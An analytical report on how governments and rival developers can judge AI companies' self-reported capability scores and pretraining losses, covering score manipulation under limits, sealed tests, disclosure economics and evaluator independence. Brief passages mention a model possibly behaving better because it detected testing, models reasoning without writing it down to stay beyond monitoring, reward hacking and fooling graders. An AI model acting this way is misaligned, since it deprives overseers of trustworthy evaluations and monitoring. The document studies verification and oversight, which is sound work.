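The recent trend in OpenAI's pretraining losses is also hard to interpret. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The capabilities index did not speed up nearly as much.

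METR has since hypothesized that models may differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model could then get much better at predicting the next token but improve less at work that takes thousands of tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve might come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested on a fairly small amount of text.

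Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. If OpenAI's log-perplexity kept falling from 0.732 at its recent rate, it would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. Developers would have little time to negotiate a limit above that range. The basis for the range is also uncertain. OpenAI's models began solving major open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, but Mowshowitz points out that many things about the models were improving at once, so the lower log-perplexity may not have caused the advance.

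Equal steps in loss may not mean equal steps in ability either. Some text is unpredictable, so no model can reach zero loss, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code. If it were 0.65, the fall from 0.761 to 0.732 would have removed 26 percent of the avoidable error, although the loss fell by only 4 percent. Pachocki expects small reductions in loss near this minimum to bring larger jumps in ability.

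### How a limit changes the incentive

A developer that publishes its perplexity to impress people wants the number to be low. If an agreement required it to stop development once perplexity fell to a set level, it would want to report a higher number, much as a company may prefer a low score on a dangerous-capability test.

Kaplan argues that a developer could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Training usually ends with a phase of smaller and smaller adjustments, which lowers the loss. A developer could change that phase, train the model partly on a goal other than predicting the next token, or test it on text in an unfamiliar format. Reinforcement learning could still produce an equally good product, and customers don't pay for low perplexity. To lower its score on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors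 could catch that lie more easily than a manipulated loss.

This seems right for released models. But an unreleased model has no customers to disappoint, so a company could use poor settings to lower its capability score and lose little by doing so.

Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers more dangerous. A faulty reward can teach a model to pursue high scores by any means. Anthropic ran automated tests for misbehaviour on four models that went through the later stages of training together, and found less misbehaviour in those with larger pretrained models. The scores, where lower is better, were 3.19 (Haiku 5.5), 3.10 (Sonnet 5.5), 2.79 (Opus 5.5) and 2.67 (Fable 5.2).

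That is weak support for a general rule. It covers four models from one company, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better than it would outside a test. OpenAI worries, conversely, that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that this happens but thinks developers can improve the monitoring models at the same pace.

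Anthropic would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add capability indexes, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. This position doesn't look especially self-serving. By Anthropic's own figures, a limit based on the capabilities index would stop Fable 5.2 before GPT-6.2 Astra. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Kaplan also wants companies to wait before using a new model to develop its successor.

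### What a suspicious rival would have to verify

Before relying on a company's reported perplexity, a rival would need to know which model the company had measured and whether that model's training data had included the test text. The rival would also need to know how much later training and tools had added to the model's capabilities, and whether the company was hiding a stronger model.

Customers can use an API to test how well a finished model works with tools, which perplexity doesn't measure, but not to check the published losses. Those losses describe models straight after pretraining, and later training changes the finished model's predictions. Many APIs also don't return the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity on a customer's own text. If a developer publishes the weights of its pretrained model, as some Chinese companies have, anyone can calculate its perplexity on any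 text.

An outside body could deal with contamination by testing the model on secret text written after its training ended. It would first publish a digital fingerprint of the text, so that nobody could swap the text later. It would then reveal the text one token at a time, and the developer would have to submit the model's probabilities for each token before seeing it. A good score would be hard to fake because the probabilities must add up to one, so the developer couldn't assign a high probability to every possible token.

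A company could still fake a bad score. Suppose its model has a log-perplexity of 0.70 and the limit allows nothing below 0.75. Before submitting each prediction, the company cuts every probability by 6 percent and moves what it removed to a token that never appears in the text. This adds −ln(0.94), or about 0.06, and the model passes with 0.76. An inspector who saw the full list of probabilities would notice this, but the company could spread the 6 percent over thousands of unlikely tokens, or run an older model instead. A sealed test can therefore prove that a company's model is at least as good as reported, but it can't prove that the model is no better, which is what enforcing a limit requires.

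That would require an inspector to identify the model's files, watch the company run the test on them, and confirm from training records that the company's newest systems came from the same files. The inspector would also need records of how the company's computers had been used, to check for an undisclosed model. The embedded evaluators at both companies might be able to do some of this if their agreements allowed it.

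METR's investigation of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research gives an idea of what outsiders would then learn. METR published its conclusions, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk. A foreign government in the same position would have to decide whether to slow down its own companies on the word of evaluators its rivals had chosen.

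## How much weight a rival can place on a self-reported result

Governments and competitors usually have to react to a developer's claim before anyone has checked it. They can still look at how earlier claims turned out and what the developer would gain by leaving something out.

### How the earlier claims turned out

| Claim | Error | Cause | Who checked it | Time taken | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
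| Llama 4's rank on LMArena | Too high | Different model variant | LMArena | One week | Public weights, LMArena's voters |
| Best of many private variants on Chatbot Arena | Too high by a disputed amount | Selective reporting | Singh and colleagues | About a year | Arena's records and website |
| o3 on FrontierMath | Too high for the released model | Test-time compute, model variant | Epoch AI | Four months | The released model, unpublished problems |
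| Scores on SWE-bench Verified | Raised by contamination, lowered by faulty tests | The benchmark | OpenAI | About 18 months | API access to rivals' models |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Depends on the setup | Test setup | ARC Prize | Launch day | Access before release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag | Too short | Choice of benchmarks | CAISI | Within a month | Public weights, some private tasks |
| GPT-4's bar exam percentile | Too high | Comparison group | Martínez | About a year | Exam statistics |
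| GPT-6 Astra's danger rating for hacking | None found | – | UK AISI | Three months | A version without safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5.2's danger rating for biology | Unknown | – | Nobody yet | – | Vetted access, biologists |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's pretraining losses | Unknown | – | Nobody yet | – | Unreleased models, private text |

Nearly all the errors that outsiders found made a model look better than it was. This doesn't show that most scores are inflated, because people tend to investigate claims that look suspicious. Routine reruns have been much more favorable to developers. CAIS got roughly the same scores as the developers on SWE-Bench Pro, and CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's results for GLM-5.2.

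In most of the disputed cases, the developer had measured what it reported, but readers took the number to mean something it didn't. Rerunning the developer's exact test would therefore have confirmed several of the misleading claims.

Outsiders checked results fastest when they could download the model or had access before its release. They had to wait four months to test o3, and they still can't check the pretraining losses. But a result can go unchecked even when outsiders have what they need. Anyone with the exam statistics could have questioned GPT-4's reported exam percentile in March 2023.

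### What to infer from a missing score

In the early 1980s, economists began modelling a similar problem, in which a seller knows more about a product than the buyer and decides what to reveal. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers claims that buyers can check afterwards, so the seller can leave things out but can't lie. In Grossman's example, buyers infer that a box labelled "at least six apples" holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Buyers assume the worst quality that fits the label, so the seller does best by stating the true number.

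Suppose every developer has run a hacking test, and their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If readers assume that a model with no published score would get the average, 50, developers that scored above 50 will publish. The unpublished scores then average 25, so developers that scored above 25 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with a score of zero has no reason to publish.

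Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result and pointed out that it assumes buyers can check both the product information and the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom then looked at a buyer who has time for only *k* of the seller's *N* results. The seller shows the *k* best, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one shown. This describes a launch announcement with ten benchmarks fairly well, but the buyer in the model knows how many results exist. Readers of Arena's leaderboard can't verify *N*, a case Milgrom mentioned but didn't explore.

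Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't affect the company's future earnings. One answer is that outsiders can't tell whether the manager has any information to release. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a Stanford course, gives the mathematics. If *p* is the probability that a developer never ran the test, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the developer will publish only a score above

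$$T = 100 \times \frac{\sqrt{p}}{1+\sqrt{p}}$$

If *p* is 25 percent, the cut-off is 33. Half of all developers then publish nothing. Half of those never ran the test and would have averaged 50, while the other half are hiding scores that average about 17. A reader can't tell the two groups apart and should guess 33 for both. A developer with a score of 20 gains 13 points in the reader's estimate by not publishing it.

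If the chance that a developer skipped the test falls to 1 percent, the cut-off falls to 9. A rule requiring developers to list the tests they ran, even without the results, would therefore pressure them to publish the results too. Türkoğlu's proposal that developers state what they are withholding would have a similar effect.

These models all assume that the seller wants to look as good as possible, but an AI developer may not always want that on a hacking or biology test. Smith summarises a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which good news makes an outside party more likely to do something that harms the firm. In some outcomes, the firm discloses only middling results. An AI developer that feared export controls might likewise publish a respectable hacking score but withhold an alarming one. So a rival shouldn't treat a missing hacking score as a sign of weakness, and in GLM-5.2's case it wasn't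 one.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) reviews evidence from other markets, which suggests that unravelling is often incomplete. Under voluntary nutrition labelling, makers of healthier food tend to disclose and makers of less healthy food often don't. Restaurants improved their practices when they had to display hygiene grades prominently. But public ratings of healthcare providers also gave them a reason to choose their patients. Similarly, if benchmark scores were compulsory, developers might respond by training for the tests.

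### When nobody can check the claim

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied claims that the listener can't verify at all. They found that an informed speaker will report only a broad range that contains the truth, and that communication can be more informative when the speaker's and listener's interests are closer.

A simple version shows why the claim has to be vague. Suppose a model's true score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the developer wants readers to think it is 10 points higher. If readers believed exact figures, the developer would add 10. Readers would learn to subtract 10, and the developer would then add more.

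But readers could believe a developer that said only "below 30" or "above 30". They would guess the middle of the stated range, 15 or 65. A developer with a true score of 30 wants readers to believe 40, which is 25 points from both guesses, so neither claim helps it more. Developers with higher scores prefer to say "above 30" and those with lower scores prefer "below 30", so each developer's claim is honest.

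If the developer wanted to exaggerate by only one point, it could credibly distinguish up to seven ranges, but if it wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, readers would learn nothing. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker can reveal everything when its interests are identical to the listener's, but when their interests are completely opposed, talk is no more useful to either side than babbling.

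Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from checkable claims to claims that can be faked without penalty, with claims that carry some penalty for lying in between. Companies and governments are rarely at either extreme. Most statements about AI models fall between the two, since a developer caught lying could lose customers or, in California, pay a fine if the lie concerned catastrophic risk.

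### Downloadable, API-only and unreleased models

The theory's implications depend on whether a model's weights are public. If they are, readers are close to the conditions Grossman and Milgrom assume, and they can run a missing test themselves instead of guessing why the score was left out. That limits how much a developer gains by omitting it. DeepSeek reported no hacking benchmark for V4 Pro, and within weeks CAISI had published a hacking score. Publishing weights therefore works a little like a warranty, although nobody can tell from the weights how many other versions the developer trained and rejected.

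For a model available only through an API, customers can check most of the published scores and run some of the missing tests. Dye's problem remains for results they can't reproduce. Customers don't know how many variants the developer tried, and filters may stop them from testing the model on hacking or biology. When such a result is missing, a reader should lower their estimate of the model's capability somewhat without assuming the worst.

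Claims about unreleased models are closest to Crawford and Sobel's case. Anthropic reported the pretraining losses of its three internal models to three decimal places, but a suspicious reader should conclude only that Anthropic has a model better than its best public one. Even that conclusion depends on knowing whether the company would want to overstate or understate its capabilities, and a company may want to impress investors while reassuring regulators.

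A planned release makes a self-reported result more credible, because the developer knows that people will soon test the model. But this works only if the company releases the same model it reported on. OpenAI released a different version of o3, and a year after Meta advertised Behemoth's scores, it still hadn't released the model.

Grossman also discussed products whose quality is too hard to describe or verify. A car maker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can offer to pay for repairs if the car breaks down. A developer could similarly promise refunds if an agreed tester scored the released model more than, say, five points below the announced score. The promise would cost an honest developer little but would be expensive for one that had tested a different model from the one it released.

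### Discounting a score

For claims that can eventually be checked, a rival can do better than general suspicion. It can think of a published score as a sum:

$$\text{reported score} = \text{true capability} + \text{selection bias} + \text{setup effect} + \text{noise}$$

True capability here means the average score the released model would get across all the relevant tests in an ordinary setup. A self-reported score can differ from this because of selection bias, which comes from publishing the favourable results, the setup effect, which is the gain from the developer's prompt, tools, token budget and number of attempts, and noise, which is chance variation. On an old public benchmark, contamination also biases the score. Outsiders can estimate that bias only by testing the model on fresh questions or checking what it has memorised.

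A tester can estimate the noise roughly from the number of questions. To measure the effect of the setup, it can run the same model in the developer's setup and in an ordinary one. It can also try many reasonable prompts and see where the published score falls among the results. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) took the second approach with embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that a search program can compare meanings. Most of the published scores were above the median score across different prompts. The paper notes that this can happen without cheating, because a developer may simply report the prompt that worked best during development.

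A developer can reduce the effect of setup on a comparison by rerunning every model itself. Türkoğlu notes that the French company Mistral did this for Mistral 7B.

On launch day, a rival may have no independent test results for the new model, but it can judge the reported score by the record of similar claims. For each past claim, it subtracts the independent score from the reported one. The average difference estimates the total bias, and the spread of the differences indicates how wrong the next estimate could be.

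CAIS's reruns of SWE-Bench Pro provide five such differences, using the Codex results for OpenAI's models. The developers' scores were higher than CAIS's by 3.0, 3.7, 0.3 and 0.2 points, and in one case lower by 3.3. The average difference is 0.8 points and the standard deviation is 2.8. If a developer announced 80 percent for a released model on a similar test, a rival should expect an outsider to measure about 79. With only five past cases, the 95 percent range around that estimate runs from about 71 to 88, so a rival whose model scores 75 couldn't be sure it was behind.

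That discount would have been much too small for o3. OpenAI's FrontierMath scores for o3 and o3-mini were about 15 and 21 points higher than Epoch AI's. Two differences from one company are too few to give a precise correction, but they show that a rival needs separate records for scores announced before release or obtained in a setup that customers can't use. It should also decide which record applies before it sees the next announcement. Otherwise, officials who want the developer to look weak can pick the record with the largest discount.

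An outside tester's results also depend on its setup. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI measured DeepSeek V4 Pro about seven points below DeepSeek's figure, but it also measured Claude Opus 4.6 about two points below the figure in DeepSeek's report. If CAISI's setup usually lowers scores by about two points, about five points of the V4 Pro gap remain. CAISI's score for V4 Pro alone has a standard error of 2.8 points, so chance could account for those five as well.

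### Publishing the best half

Selection bias can be large even when every published score is correct. Suppose two models, A and B, are equally good on average over 20 benchmarks, but the differences between their scores on individual tests follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. A's developer publishes only the ten tests on which A did best against B.

If a developer publishes the best share *q* of a large number of results, the average lead it shows is too high by

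$$\text{selection bias} = \sigma \, \frac{\varphi(z)}{q}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the differences, *z* is the point on a standard bell curve that cuts off the top share *q*, and φ(*z*) is the height of the curve there. For the best half, *z* is 0 and the height is 0.399, so the bias is 5 × 0.399 / 0.5, or 4.0 points. With exactly 20 benchmarks it is slightly smaller, 3.8 points. Model A appears to lead by about 4 points although the two are equal. If its developer published only the best five results, the apparent lead would be about 6 points, and if it published the best 15, about 2.

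More careful measurement won't remove this bias, because A really is better at the ten published tests. An outsider who reran them would confirm every result. To detect the bias, the outsider would have to run the other ten, on which A trails by about 4 points on average. By contrast, when a developer picks the luckiest of several equally good variants on Chatbot Arena, new votes gradually correct the score.

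Five points may be a low estimate of how much real comparisons vary. On CAISI's nine benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 5 points ahead of Opus 4.6 to 17 behind, with a standard deviation of about 9. Publishing the best half of a large set with that much variation would add between six and seven points. The formula also treats the tests as independent, but a model tends to do well or badly at a whole skill. A developer could therefore get a similar effect by leaving out one skill and reporting everything else honestly.

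A reader who knows that 20 tests exist can reverse the calculation. Following Milgrom's rule, the reader assumes that each missing result is no better than the worst published one, which is about zero in this example. The ten missing results should then average about 4 points behind, making the overall difference zero. A reader who doesn't know how many tests exist can list the benchmarks that competing developers reported in the same month and treat any that this developer left out as missing. This will sometimes be wrong, because a developer may have skipped a test for lack of time.

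Governments can add a selection bias of their own. Milgrom's paper also covers the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder in an auction tends to have overestimated what the prize is worth. Similarly, if a government watches ten foreign developers and reacts to the most impressive announcement, it will tend to pick the developer whose score was most exaggerated or luckiest. It should discount that score more than one from a developer it had chosen to watch in advance.

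### When a score is a minimum

Whether to subtract the setup effect depends on what the reader wants to know. A customer choosing a product should subtract it. A government that wanted to know what OpenAI could do in December 2024 should have kept the 25 percent for o3, because OpenAI could use the expensive setup itself.

If the model had never seen the questions and solved them without help, its score is a minimum for what the developer could do with it. The developer could allow more time or write better tools, and it may already have a stronger model. In its July tests, CAISI tried to get closer to the maximum by running Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the outer safeguards that publicly available versions of such models have. It left in place the refusals trained into the models, so the results may still be too low. Someone who has downloaded GLM-5.2 can remove its trained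 refusals as well.

A score may overstate what a company or state can do if the model memorized the answers, looked them up or fooled the grader, or if the developer counted the best of many attempts when the real task allows only one. For a state, the number of copies of the model it can run also matters. If two countries have models with equal hacking scores but one has nine times the computing power, that country can attack or defend far more networks at once, so the equal score overstates what the other country can do.

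A low score never establishes the most a model can do. The tester may have used poor settings, and a company facing restrictions may prefer a low result. Chance alone can also put a score further below the model's real success rate than people might expect. Kimi K3 gained full control of the target in none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. If its real success rate were 7 percent, it would still fail all 41 about one time in 20. An attacker with many targets could do a lot of damage at that rate.

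A success on a new and difficult problem is stronger evidence than a failure. If outsiders can examine the record, a working attack on an unfamiliar network proves that the model could carry out that attack at least once, no matter who ran the test.

### Who can repeat the tests

The United States can check Chinese claims more easily than China can check American ones. CAISI could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but a Chinese evaluator needs access to the leading American models that the developer or the US government can withdraw.

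In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). For the roughly two and a half weeks in between, outsiders who depended on the public version couldn't repeat any of Anthropic's tests of its newest model.

On 26 June OpenAI also confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the federal government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) adds that OpenAI didn't want this to become the normal procedure. While such a restriction lasts, a foreign government has to rely on OpenAI's scores or on testers the US government has approved.

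Chinese evaluators have tested American models. Concordia AI, based in Beijing, launched a platform in 2025 that tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Concordia's *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* says that developers' self-assessments lack standardisation and independent verification. It doesn't explain how Concordia got access to the American models.

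Results on Cybench, the public hacking benchmark, show how far evaluators in different countries can disagree. The best score on Concordia's platform was 40 percent, while CAISI reported 73.5 percent for GPT-5. If Concordia ran GPT-5 on Cybench, as it did on a biology test, the model scored at most little more than half of what CAISI reported. The gap could have come from a simpler agent program or from refusals by a model with its safeguards on. An official in Beijing who relied on the platform could have badly underestimated the hacking ability of American models, even though Concordia had reported its results honestly.

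China would face less of this problem if American companies published their weights, but that would also give everyone the companies' most dangerous models. More realistically, American testers could publish enough of their settings for a Chinese evaluator with API access to reproduce their score on a harmless benchmark. If the evaluator succeeded, it would have more reason to trust the same testers' results on hacking.

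### Who the evaluators depend on

Independent evaluators can also depend on developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. But companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. METR's list of past evaluations describes those of GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 as partnerships with the developer, and those of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as having "no company involvement".

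METR can therefore test a Chinese open-weight model without the company's consent, but it needs cooperation to look inside an American company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents used within Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and was possible only because all four took part. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This is useful, but a developer that expected an embarrassing report could decline to take part next time.

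Epoch AI built FrontierMath with OpenAI's funding, and Artificial Analysis and Scale AI sell services to the AI industry. CAISI, a US government body, doesn't depend on developers for money, but it has a government's interests. Its 2025 report on DeepSeek called Chinese models "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). That wording gives Chinese readers good reason to consider those interests when they weigh CAISI's results.

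An evaluator's dependence on a company probably affects its published scores less than its choice of tests or the timing of its reports. Anyone with the same access can catch a false score, but it is very hard to prove that an evaluator avoided a test because the test might annoy the company. A rival should therefore ask each evaluator what it wasn't allowed to examine and who could stop it from publishing.

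A result that goes against the evaluator's interest deserves extra weight. Epoch AI published a score of about 10 percent for o3 after taking money from OpenAI, and CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four science and mathematics tests. Developers' own statements can be persuasive for the same reason. DeepSeek had nothing obvious to gain by saying that its model trailed the best by three to six months, so a reader on launch day could have been fairly confident that it trailed by at least three months.
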